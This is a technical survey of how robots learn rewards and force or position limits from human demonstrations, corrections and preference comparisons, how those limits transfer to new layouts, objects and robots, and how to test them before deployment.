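Suppose the wiping robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer a light touch or a firm one, and it asks them to choose between two forces. Whether the options are 10 and 10.1 newtons or 10 and 20 newtons, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. The person can't tell 10 from 10.1 newtons, so they are just as uncertain and the robot learns almost nothing. If 10 and 20 newtons differ by three points of reward, the noisy-choice model with β = 1 predicts that the person will pick the better option 95% of the time. The person's uncertainty is then about 0.28 bits, so the robot gains about 0.72 bits.

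Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with people. Fifteen answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Both groups rated the questions chosen by information as easier in all their tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, people also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The method also lets the designer set a minimum value for each question, based for example on the person's time, and the robot stops asking when no question meets its minimum.

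A robot can use the same measure to choose between kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues proposed asking for whichever type is expected to provide the most information, and tried a similar rule in simulated grid worlds with three features. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave the fast start of demonstrations and the precision of comparisons. INQUIRE, an algorithm Fitzgerald and colleagues published in 2022, can also ask for corrections and lets a designer give each type of query its own cost.

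The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues note that somebody who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that no easy correction would have been good enough. A robot doesn't use this information if it treats being switched off only as a comparison between stopping and carrying on.

### Starting with a demonstration

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* also introduced DemPref, a method that collects demonstrations first and then comparisons. The demonstrations give the robot a rough estimate of the weights, so it doesn't waste questions on weights that are obviously wrong.

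In simulation, a robot that learned only from comparisons needed 30 of them in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with a robot arm to match the results of one demonstration plus ten comparisons. With the arm, which is hard to control well, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, but still better results than none.

Bıyık and colleagues then had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal, stay low and avoid an obstacle. Each person gave five demonstrations to one system, and one demonstration plus 15 comparisons to the other. The researchers tested the learned rewards in layouts different from the one used for teaching. People judged the robot trained with comparisons to be better at the task and preferred to use that system again (p < 0.05 for both). The robot trained only on demonstrations often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that it didn't try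 to reach the goal.

However, people did not find the system with comparisons significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions. This study also used the older method of choosing questions, and one participant had trouble understanding what was being asked. People gave demonstrations with a keyboard, and several struggled to control the arm. The result therefore supports comparisons over clumsy demonstrations by remote control, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better than pushing the arm by hand.

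The researchers also give a proof that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions after it has seen a demonstration. The proof is convincing for a single question. For a series of questions, it relies on the assumption that picking the best question each time gives the best series, which isn't always true.

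Mehta and Losey cite this result to support their default order of demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons. The order seems reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover corrections. A correction depends on what the robot is doing at the time, so it won't be equally informative early and late.

### What people have tested

Mehta and Losey also ran a study with 15 people and a real robot arm. Five people taught it to carry a cup close to a table, five taught it to keep away from them, and five taught it to scoop and pour. Each person used four learning methods and gave each method six pieces of feedback. The combined method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Two of the other methods received six demonstrations each, and one received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

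The combined method had lower regret than all three alternatives when people taught the arm to keep its distance, and lower regret than two of them in the other tasks (p < 0.05). But the methods also differed in how they learned, so the study can't show whether the mix of feedback lowered the regret. People didn't find it significantly easier to give feedback to the combined method. The whole process took about 10 minutes with this method and more than 15 with two of the others, and this may have influenced which method people preferred.

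None of these human studies had people teach the same task once with only corrections and once with only comparisons. The two methods have been tested directly against each other only in simulation, where the results depend on how the researchers modeled a correction. A fair test would allow the same amount of time for each method, rather than the same number of corrections and comparisons, because watching two trajectories usually takes longer than giving one push.

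A robot that is missing a feature can learn the wrong thing from comparisons, just as it can from pushes. In another simulation, Mehta and Losey had 500 simulated people each give one demonstration and ten comparisons. When DemPref had all three relevant features, it did better than the neural network. When it lacked one, its performance got worse as people answered more questions, because it fit their answers using only the two features it had.

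### Better is not the same as acceptable

Preference comparisons can fail to reveal how much force a person will accept, no matter how many the robot collects. Suppose three people all want the wiping arm to press as lightly as possible, but the most they will accept is 5, 15 and 30 newtons. All three would choose 10 newtons over 20, even though the first person would accept neither. They would also choose the lighter force in every other pair, so their answers wouldn't show the robot that their limits differ.

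The robot needs to offer an option that is clearly acceptable, such as not wiping the table at all. The first person would rather have a dirty table than 10 newtons of force, while the other two would choose the wiping. Ordinary comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to every trajectory's score doesn't change which one is preferred. Including the option of doing nothing provides a fixed reference point, and any trajectory that scores below it is unacceptable.

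With this option, the robot can find a limit quickly. If the limit is somewhere between 0 and 40 newtons, the robot can ask whether the person would rather have wiping at 20 newtons or no wiping, and then halve the remaining range with each question. Five correct answers narrow the range to 1.25 newtons. As with limits learned from pushes, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true value, so the robot should repeat questions near the estimated limit. It should also never apply a force above its fixed safety limit just to ask about it.

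Including an option to do nothing doesn't fully show whether a refusal reflects a limit or a trade-off. Someone who refuses 12 newtons on a nearly clean table may think the wiping isn't worth it. The robot can ask again about a stubborn stain. If the person accepts 12 newtons this time, the first refusal reflected a trade-off. A limit is more likely if they still refuse however much dirt the arm would remove.

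Bıyık and colleagues offer people a third answer, "About Equal", which makes questions easier to answer. In their model, a person who values both trajectories equally gives this answer 46% of the time at the setting they used. But someone who finds both 30 and 31 newtons painful could reasonably answer "About Equal", and the robot would learn nothing about whether either force is acceptable.

Corrections have a similar weakness. If a person reduces the force from 20 newtons to 10, the robot learns that the change was worth the effort, but 10 newtons may still be too much. If the person then lets the arm carry on, that is some evidence that they accept the new force, though people often hold back from making corrections.

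A stop comes closest to showing what force is acceptable, because the alternative to carrying on is to do nothing more. But Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as holding the same position, so an arm already pressing on somebody with 20 newtons would keep pressing. For a stop to show what force is acceptable, it should make the arm back away, and the robot should compare its plan with that retreat.

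### Seeing force and feeling it

People can compare forces only if they can perceive them, and the whiteboard test suggests that force may not be visible in a video. Someone who watches two videos of wiping may choose the one with the smoother motion or the cleaner board, and the robot could wrongly learn a preference about force from that choice. Showing the measured force next to each video would help, but few people know what 10 newtons feels like on their skin.

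It is better to let the person feel both options. A massage robot could press twice on the same part of someone's arm, within its fixed limit, and ask which press was more comfortable and whether either was too much. This is still a preference comparison, but it is less safe than showing a video. An advantage of corrections is that the person is often already touching the robot's arm, although the contact isn't the only thing they feel.

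The disadvantage of a correction is that the person has to be within reach of a robot that is already making a mistake. This may be acceptable when the wiping arm presses too hard on a table, but if the arm is about to trap someone's hand, correction is a bad way to teach it because the person has to grab the arm.

### When a comparison is the better choice

People can compare trajectories entirely in simulation, before the robot moves. A designer can safely show them simulated trajectories that would break a glass or bruise an arm in the real world. The designer can also put the same question to many people, or to one person twice to check how consistent their answers are. An accidental push on a real robot arm is much harder to repeat under the same conditions.

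Comparing trajectories also takes no skill at moving a robot. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table. All their demonstrations stop short, so the robot may learn to stop there too. But the same person can easily choose between two trajectories that reach the far side. This matters most for people with limited strength or movement, who are among the most likely to need a robot's help.

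Even people who can operate a machine well may not want it to behave as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. A robot may also be able to make motions that no person can demonstrate, such as setting a cup down so slowly that the force rises by 1 newton at a time, or moving two arms in perfect coordination. People can recognize that such a motion is gentler even if they can't produce it or push the robot into it.

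A robot with a good simulator and a patient user could therefore learn most of its weights from well-chosen comparisons. Corrections are still useful for errors that appear only in real use. With either method, the robot has to ask the user what is acceptable to learn a safety limit. The table applies this to robots such as the wiping arm.

| Consideration | Choose corrections if | Choose comparisons if |
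|---|---|---|
| Visibility of force | The person can feel the contact through the arm, or the robot can measure it separately from their push | The person can feel both options, or the display shows force clearly |
| Human effort | The arm is easy to reach and move | The person can't move the arm well but has time to watch pairs of trajectories |
| Risk | The error is harmless while the person is correcting it | The error could hurt someone, and a simulation can show it |
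| Data budget | The person will give only a few pieces of feedback, ideally after one demonstration | The person will answer 15 or more questions, and the robot can choose them well |
| Limit on position or speed | The person can see the limit coming and push before the robot crosses it | The robot can show trajectories on both sides of the limit and offer to do nothing |
| Limit on force | The person can react before the force is too high | "Don't do the task" is one of the options |
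| Rare danger | The designer doesn't know what might go wrong, and a stop button makes the arm retreat | The designer knows the danger and can build pairs that differ in it |

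## Whether a learned reward or limit holds in a new context

Whether a robot can still use a learned reward or limit in a new context depends on what has changed. For example, a person might teach a robot arm to carry a mug low over a table and to wipe that table with at most 10 newtons of force. The next day, a laptop may have moved, a bowl of berries may be on the table, or someone else may be home.

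| What is new | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A later part of the same task | The arm reaches a second table | Studies with people and real arms |
| The layout | The laptop is on the other side | Some tests on real arms, plus theory and small simulations |
| The object or task | The cup is empty, or the arm picks up a berry | Mostly simulations |
| The robot | A heavier, slower arm takes over | Theory and a simulated car |
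| The person | A visitor uses the robot | Small studies that show how much people differ |

The most direct evidence is for transfer within a task. In the 2017 study by Bajcsy and colleagues, people spent less time pushing the arm when it used their pushes to replan the rest of its motion. However, the same fault ran through the whole motion, so the study didn't test whether what the arm learned in one part holds in a different part. Bıyık and colleagues tested rewards outside the layout used for teaching, and people preferred those learned partly from comparisons.

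### What one layout can't teach

The cup beside the laptop, which made feature traces ambiguous, can also keep a learned reward from transferring to a new layout. If any path that comes closer to one comes closer to the other by the same amount, only the sum of their weights affects how the robot ranks paths. If the true weights are −2 for closeness to the laptop and 0 for closeness to the cup, the weights 0 and −2 rank every path in the same order. No amount of feedback in this layout can show which pair is right. If somebody then moves the cup to the far end of the table, a robot with the wrong pair will avoid the cup and carry coffee over the laptop.

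Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take the feature differences between all pairs of trajectories in one layout, and call the set of directions they span V₁. Call the same set for another layout V₂. If V₂ includes a direction outside V₁, there is a vector u at right angles to everything in V₁ but not to everything in V₂. Adding any multiple ε of u to the true weights θ makes no difference in the first layout:

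(θ + εu) · ΔΦ = θ · ΔΦ

In the second layout, a large enough ε reverses at least one preference. With the laptop and cup, every ΔΦ is a multiple of (1, 1), so u can be (1, −1). Setting ε to 2 turns the true weights (−2, 0) into the wrong ones (0, −2).

A designer can check for this problem without knowing what the person wants, because V₁ depends only on the features and the paths the robot could take. If two features always change together in the teaching layout, someone should move an object so that the features can vary separately. The scene edits described earlier do this on a small scale.

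A learned reward can pass this check and still fail in a new context. Suppose the reward has separate weights for path length and for crossing the laptop, and the teaching layout allows detours of up to 1 extra meter. The person prefers every detour to crossing the laptop, so the robot learns that crossing is worse than 1 extra meter, but not whether it is as bad as 2 extra meters or 5. In a room where the detour adds 3 meters, the robot would cross the laptop if it had settled on 2 and take the detour if it had settled on 5.

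Larian and colleagues illustrate the effect of layout with two gridworlds made of white and gray cells. The grids share the same two features and true weights, but differ in where the colored cells and the end cell are. All the weights that fit the best behavior in the first grid also fit the best behavior in the second, but some that fit in the second don't fit in the first. A robot taught only in the first grid would therefore do well in both, while one taught only in the second might do poorly in the first.

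They also sampled 200 layouts of six cells each. Some layouts narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more gray cells, left a much larger region possible. The researchers calculated these regions from optimal demonstrations alone. Unlimited comparisons might have narrowed them further, so the results don't show how much would remain undecided after every kind of feedback.

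### Choosing where to teach

The teaching method of Larian and colleagues first lists every half-space that feedback in any of the training layouts could provide. It then picks layouts one at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered, and afterward picks pieces of feedback the same way.

The researchers also tested the method in a gridworld of 36 cells, holding out 10 of 50 layouts as they had in the lava world described earlier. Average regret on the held-out layouts was zero for all four types of feedback, compared with close to zero in the lava world. In both worlds, the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left some regret in every case.

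In the gridworld, the method needed an average of 4.3 layouts for demonstrations, 5.8 for stops, 6.3 for comparisons and 6.9 for corrections. Random feedback came from slightly more layouts, between 5.2 and 7.7, but did worse. The choice of layouts and feedback therefore mattered more than the number of layouts.

These simulated worlds are small, every move has a predictable outcome, and the robot already has the right features. The teacher knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, and the held-out layouts come from the same generator as the teaching layouts. A real kitchen can contain something that matters to the person but appears in none of the teaching layouts. Still, the result suggests that ten corrections spread over five well-chosen layouts may teach a robot more than ten corrections in one layout.

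### A full cup and an empty one

Some preferences depend on context. A person may want a full cup kept away from a laptop but not mind where an empty one goes. Adding fullness to the weighted sum as a separate feature doesn't change which path the robot chooses, because the cup is equally full on every path the arm could take, and the new term adds the same number to every path's score.

The reward needs a feature that combines closeness and fullness, such as closeness × fullness, where fullness runs from 0 to 1. With a weight of −2, carrying a full cup at a closeness of 0.8 lowers the reward by 1.6 points, and carrying an empty cup there doesn't lower it.

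Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, train a neural network to learn such combinations, which they call calibrated features. The network takes one ordinary feature and the full state of the scene and outputs an adjusted value for that feature. To teach it, a person compares two states and says which better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. The person can also say that both respect it equally, which is the right answer for two empty cups at different distances. Ordinary preference comparisons then set the features' weights. If the person later cares more about speed, only these weights have to change.

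The researchers tested this with simulated users and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, and the context was the heat of a stove plus the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. The baseline methods learned a shared representation from up to 50 different training preferences. After the initial training, calibrated features reached the same accuracy as the baselines with a tenth as many preference comparisons. With five to ten comparisons, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate.

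The savings don't account for the initial training, which took 100 answers when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. In the experiments with one such feature, the new method was also told which feature it was and used all 100 answers on it, while the comparison methods had to learn which one it was. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

When the cup's fullness could take any value, the networks also didn't fully learn that distance from the laptop stops mattering if the cup is empty. Random pairs of states rarely covered that case well enough, so a builder should ask several questions about contexts where a feature ought to have no effect.

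Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on its sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on its heat. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the unadjusted ones, even after 25 answers. Fifty answers worked better than 25, but 100 were not significantly better than 50. Participants judged pictures of what the robot had learned rather than its movements.

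The same study suggests that what a robot learns from one person may not suit another. For distance from a person, six of the twelve participants shared one pattern, and the other six had five different variations of it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and five each had their own. The most common setting would have suited only about half the group. It could be a useful starting point for a new user, but the robot would still need that user's corrections.

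### Using words to pick out what matters

A learned reward can also fail in a new layout because it depends on something irrelevant. If the person sat on the left in every demonstration, a neural network may learn to score paths by where the person sits, although the demonstrations were meant to teach it to avoid the laptop.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model chooses which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant to the instruction. During training, the method adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalizes the reward network if its output changes, so the network gradually learns to ignore those numbers.

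In simulation, an arm carried a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The researchers trained the network on 40 preferences, adapted it to 30 new ones and tested it on new arrangements of the objects. A network that received the instruction without a penalty on the influence of supposedly irrelevant numbers needed about 4.7 times as much data for the same accuracy. Setting those numbers to zero instead was riskier. It worked well when the numbers were chosen perfectly but poorly when the language model chose them, because one wrong choice permanently hid useful information.

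People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what the person was avoiding. The right instruction was among its guesses 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of chosen numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by the language model | 70.5% | 88.2% |
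| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers, but it may also have removed a few relevant ones. Removing a relevant number is the more serious error, because training then teaches the network to ignore something the person cares about. Asking the person "Away from what?" would be safer than guessing what they meant.

Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided a real robot arm by hand, covering 50 preferences and 12 arrangements of objects. On preferences not used in training, the network trained with the penalty had 44.8% lower regret than the one trained without it. The researchers measured regret by using each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories. This shows that the penalty improved how the rewards ranked real motions, but a planner that isn't limited to recorded trajectories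 might still find a bad path that the reward scores highly.

### Limits shared across tasks

Limits seem easier to transfer than reward weights. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. In 2018, Chou and colleagues proposed learning one limit from several tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to neural networks.

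Kim and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot ten tasks in a maze, each with its own start and goal. The robot had the reward for every task and an expert's demonstrations, but no information about where the walls were. The method repeatedly trains a policy for each task under the current limit, then looks for a single limit that best separates all these policies from the expert's behavior.

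When the method learned a maze's walls from one task, it placed false walls in areas the expert had no reason to visit. These would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate limit from each of ten tasks didn't work, whether the limits were averaged or combined to forbid everything that any of them ruled out. Training one limit on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

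All ten tasks were part of the training, so the experiment didn't test the limit on an eleventh. For new tasks there is a theoretical guarantee, provided they come at random from the same source as the training tasks. The number of training tasks it requires grows in proportion to:

log(number of candidate limits / δ) × (length of task / allowed error)²

δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the allowed error requires four times as many tasks. The guarantee covers only the average over tasks, so the robot could still badly break the limit in a rare task. Fewer tasks may be enough if the form of the limit is simple and known. When Kim and colleagues specified in advance that a limit depended only on speed, the method recovered the correct value from a single task.

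Other limits apply only in one place or for a short time, and a robot shouldn't carry them over to new contexts. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets people tell a mobile robot to avoid an area, such as one behind caution tape. An image model finds the area, and the robot's safety controller then keeps the robot out of it. In a simulated home gym, the phrase "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size. The method only adds forbidden areas, so a robot that used it every day would also need a way to remove them when they no longer apply, such as after the caution tape is taken down.

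### When another robot takes over

A limit learned from demonstrations also depends on the robot used to give them. A robot moving at 1 meter per second needs 50 centimeters to stop if it slows by 1 meter per second every second, but only 10 centimeters if it brakes five times as hard. Safe demonstrations on the slower-braking robot never show it heading for an obstacle at that speed from 30 centimeters away, so the learned limit will forbid this even for the other robot, which could stop in time.

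In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Qadri, Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the learned limit covers every state from which the demonstrating robot can't avoid failure. They then used the method of Kim and colleagues on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, with about 200 start and goal pairs. One version of the car could speed up and turn about twice as much as the other. For both versions, the learned limit resembled the set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, and this set was larger for the less agile car.

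A limit learned on a sluggish robot will be too cautious for an agile one. A limit learned on an agile robot may cover little more than the obstacle itself, so a sluggish robot may react too late if its controller checks only the next moment. A planner that looks far enough ahead will still brake in time.

Qadri and colleagues argue that a limit learned from a moderately agile robot would also make a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't seem to follow from their definitions. If the robots differ only in how strongly they can steer and brake, the less agile one can't escape any state that traps the more agile one, so forbidding those states doesn't make it too cautious. The researchers reached their conclusions about transfer by argument and didn't train one car under the other's limit.

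One suggestion is to learn limits from several robots and keep only the restrictions they share. Another is to use features that don't depend on how a robot moves, such as contact force. The force needed to dent a tomato is the same for any arm with the same contact surface. A safe approach speed does depend on the arm, because a heavier one hits harder at the same speed.

### Whether a force limit should transfer at all

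Even if a force limit can move to another robot, it may be wrong for another object. Ten newtons may suit a mug and crush a berry. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) gives these ranges for the grip force in its tasks:

| Object | Force |
|---|---|
| Chip | 0.9–1.8 N |
| Bag of milk | 1.0–3.0 N |
| Tofu | 2.0–5.0 N |
| Cherry tomato | 0.5–7.0 N |

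No single grip force suits both the chip and the tofu, and 10 newtons is too much for everything in the table. Setting a separate limit for each type of object doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026), the robot needed at least 0.5 newtons to hold a piece of tofu and capped its force at about 1.7 newtons, below the other study's whole range for tofu. The two studies may have used different tofu, piece sizes and grippers.

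An alternative is to limit how far the robot compresses the object. Strain is the compression divided by the object's original width. If the object behaves like a spring, the force limit is:

greatest force = stiffness × width × greatest strain

Suppose a berry is 15 millimeters wide with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimeter, and a tomato is 60 millimeters wide with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimeter. If both tolerate a strain of 10%, the force limit is 0.75 newtons for the berry and 12 newtons for the tomato.

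*Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* (2026) presents a controller of this kind. An operator enters the allowed strain and a minimum stiffness once for each crop and gripper, and the robot estimates each fruit's stiffness as it squeezes. In the study, no fixed force worked across sizes and stiffnesses. With the strain limit, the robot carried 92% of the objects in its range and damaged 0.3%. When it used the minimum stiffness instead of an estimate, it gripped too weakly and dropped the heavy objects.

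Any force limit also has to be lower when the contact area is smaller, because the same force produces far more pressure through an edge than through a pad.

The robot also needs enough force to hold the object. For a gripper with two flat fingers, the minimum is the object's weight divided by twice the friction coefficient. *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?* (Beveridge and Nayar, 2026) estimates mass, elasticity and friction from vision and touch during the grasp, and uses them to set the minimum force.

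A robot that learns limits from pushes could learn a limit on strain instead of force. If a person pushes the gripper back when it squeezes the tomato with 12 newtons, the robot infers a strain limit of about 10% and can calculate a force limit of 0.75 newtons for the berry. This is only a first guess, because materials tolerate different strains. In the gripper study, the strain limit was 18% for tofu and 23% for cherry tomatoes.

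A limit in newtons is cruder, but it needs only a force sensor. A strain limit fails if the robot's estimates are wrong. For example, a robot that mistakes the berry for the tomato will allow 16 times too much force. The safest design probably uses both, with a fixed maximum in newtons that no estimate can override. For an unfamiliar object, the robot should start with the lowest strain limit it has learned and let the person raise it.

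### Learning a reward or training a policy

Many current neural systems use corrections to train a policy directly, rather than to learn a reward or a limit. These systems don't need a planner or a list of features, and they let the robot work from camera images.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, train a policy on a person's interventions and also on the moments when the person lets the robot carry on. They model the chance of an intervention as:

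P(intervene) = F(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

F is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. The expected value depends on what the person thinks the robot is about to do. They are more likely to step in when an arm moves toward a glass jar than toward a plastic one, because the loss would be greater. Under the noisy-choice model, differences in value equal differences in the logarithms of the person's action probabilities. The method can therefore train the policy without working out a reward.

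A real robot arm learned to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three runs each, with a person stepping in when needed, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while other methods that learn from interventions struggled to improve. All the tests used the training task.

Such a policy will probably work less well in a new layout, because the value of an action includes what follows from it in the current scene. If the hole is moved, the person still wants the block to go through it, but the values of all the movements change. A reward for getting the block through the hole would still be correct, and the robot could use it to plan or practice again. Qadri and colleagues similarly compare learned limits to values, since both depend on how the robot moves.

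*When, Where, and What to Correct* uses corrections to narrow the robot's search and a given task reward to guide it. People corrected about eight to ten runs of each task. The robot also learned to recognize when it was about to need help, using the five moments before each correction.

| Task | Original policy | Imitating the corrections | Using the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
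| Inserting a marker | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

With the learned reward, overall success rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. Imitating the corrections instead lowered it to 30.6%, mainly because the robot got worse at stacking trays. A correction that helps in one run may be wrong in the next, even in the same task. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the method with the reward also practiced on its own and chose from fewer movements.

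The learned adjustments are unlikely to carry over to a different task. The robot needs new corrections to learn when to adjust its movements and in which directions, and the timing may also depend on who gives the corrections. The original policy stays intact, so the robot can switch the adjustments off in a new situation without losing any of its earlier abilities.

| What the robot learned | What it can reuse | What it still needs in a new context |
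|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | The trade-offs between features | The same features, and a planner or more practice |
| Policy trained on interventions | Movements in similar scenes | New interventions where the right movements differ |
| Adjustments to a fixed policy | The original policy | New corrections and practice for each task |

A learned reward transfers better than a policy only if its features still describe what matters in the new context. A neural reward that depends on where the person sat can fail in a new room just as a policy can, and a policy trained in many rooms may work better than a reward learned in one. None of these studies trained a reward and a policy on the same corrections and then changed the layout, so the case for rewards rests more on how they work than on a direct test. A builder who trains a policy can record each correction with the robot's planned motion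 and the scene, then learn a reward from those records later.

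## Checking a learned reward or limit before the robot is used

Teaching usually ends when the person stops correcting the robot. In the method that Xie and colleagues use to learn limits from pushes, it ends when the updates converge or the user is satisfied with the motion. None of these conditions shows that the arm will behave well on a table it has never wiped. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) simulated a similar stopping rule, in which the robot declared itself ready once its policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The rule was a poor guide to whether the robot had learned enough, because several similar demonstrations can leave a wrong policy unchanged.

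### A test procedure

Before testing, the builder should freeze the reward and limits, so that the robot people test is the one they will use.

The easiest check is to replay the corrections. The learned reward should score each corrected trajectory above the plan it replaced, and a learned limit should allow every motion the person accepted. The first push in the mug example passes this check. If many corrections fail, they may contradict each other, or the robot may lack a feature needed to explain them.

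Passing a test means less when the robot learned from the same corrections used in the test. Trinh and colleagues compared their own method with a rule that checked the policy against demonstrations kept out of training. The rule was about as accurate but needed more demonstrations. With only seven corrections, a builder can retrain the robot seven times, leaving out a different correction each time, and check whether it predicts the missing one.

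The builder should next test layouts and objects that were not part of the teaching. This involves writing down what the robot will meet in use, such as which cups, how full they are and where the laptop may stand, and then drawing test scenes at random from that description. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses a program to generate each scene from a numbered seed. The resulting score describes the whole range of scenes instead of a few hand-picked ones.

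The builder then tests both sides of each limit. For the wiping arm, one test checks whether the arm stays within its 10-newton limit. It uses a stain so hard to remove that pressing harder than the limit would earn extra reward, and a sensor under the table measures the force. A second test checks whether 10 newtons is the right limit by asking the person about forces slightly below and slightly above it, all within the fixed safety limit. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a similar search for a robot's failures, which concentrates tests near the boundary where the robot fails about half the time. Such tests locate a boundary efficiently, but they can't show how often the robot will fail in normal use, because they include far more borderline cases than normal use does.

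Last, the person judges behavior they did not teach. They should say whether each run is acceptable as well as how much they like it, and they should not be told which version of the robot they are watching. Including a few simulated runs that deliberately break the limit shows whether the person would notice a violation.

### What each measure can hide

Researchers who know the true weights often report how far the learned weights are from them. This distance can be misleading even with two features. Suppose the true weights on closeness and uprightness are (0.40, 0.50), and the robot can choose a low path that tilts the mug, with feature values (0.70, 0.50), or a high path that keeps it level, with feature values (0.30, 0.90).

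| Weights | Distance from true weights | Score of low path | Score of high path |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.50), true | 0 | 0.530 | 0.570 |
| (0.80, 1.00) | 0.64 | 1.060 | 1.140 |
| (0.46, 0.44) | 0.08 | 0.542 | 0.534 |

The second set of weights is much further from the true weights than the third, but unlike the third, it leads to the right path.

Regret avoids this problem because it measures the effect on behavior, but average regret can hide rare harm. A robot that loses 2 points in each of 100 trials has an average regret of 2. A robot that loses nothing in 99 trials and 100 points in the last, when it presses hard on someone's hand, has an average regret of 1, so it looks better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make the same point about a driving system that imitates routine driving more closely but responds worse to rare hazards. They give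 each requirement its own test cases and pass mark, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

They also suggest holding back whole requirements from training, in addition to test cases. This is a good idea for a household robot, but their guarantee takes a lot of testing. Their simpler method would need 3,506 freshly drawn requirements and about 70,000 test cases to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a robot does on all requirements than on those used in training.

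Fewer corrections don't always mean the robot has improved, because people sometimes leave faults uncorrected. A tester can check for this by watching recordings and counting the moments that needed a correction, including those when nobody pushed.

Satisfaction is even weaker evidence about a limit. Someone may be happy with an arm that pressed on a table with 12 newtons, because the table is clean and they couldn't see the force. Ratings can also be too coarse to distinguish between methods. When 11 people rated policies that a simulated robot had learned from them, the ratings for three stopping rules did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

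### Violations and needless caution

A learned limit can allow unacceptable actions or forbid acceptable ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose a tester tries 100 acceptable presses and 100 unacceptable ones. One learned limit allows 10 of the unacceptable presses, and another forbids 10 of the acceptable ones. Both are 95% accurate, but only the first could hurt someone. With the second, the robot may leave stains on the table, and its owner may eventually switch the limit off.

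*CORE-RL* (2026) reports task failures and safety violations separately for simulated robots. These are its results for a simulated car, with 10,000 runs per training method. The two methods marked "with safety penalty" adjust a penalty during training to keep the car's safety cost down.

| Training method | Task failed | Safety budget exceeded | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
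| PPO with safety penalty | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| TRPO with safety penalty | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

Someone who looked only at task success would choose the first car, even though it exceeded its safety budget in almost a fifth of its runs. A robot can fail a task for reasons other than needless caution, so the tester of a learned limit should also count how often the robot avoided something the person would have accepted.

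The same experiments show why tests should include imperfect sensors. Adding a little random noise to the first car's readings of its own state raised its task failure rate from 0% to 70%.

### Why 299 trials

Suppose the builder wants to show that the arm uses excessive force in fewer than 1% of trials. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

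0.99²⁹⁸ = 5.004%

0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.954%

The builder therefore needs 299 trials without a violation. A shorter test supports a much weaker claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 perfect trials and 5.8% after 50.

A test can allow some violations if the builder decides how many beforehand. Showing a violation rate below 1% with the same confidence then takes 473 trials with at most one violation, or 628 with at most two. If the builder changes the reward or limit after a violation, the count has to start again. A 1% rate may also be too high, since an arm that wipes 20 tables a day would press too hard about once every five days. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a violation.

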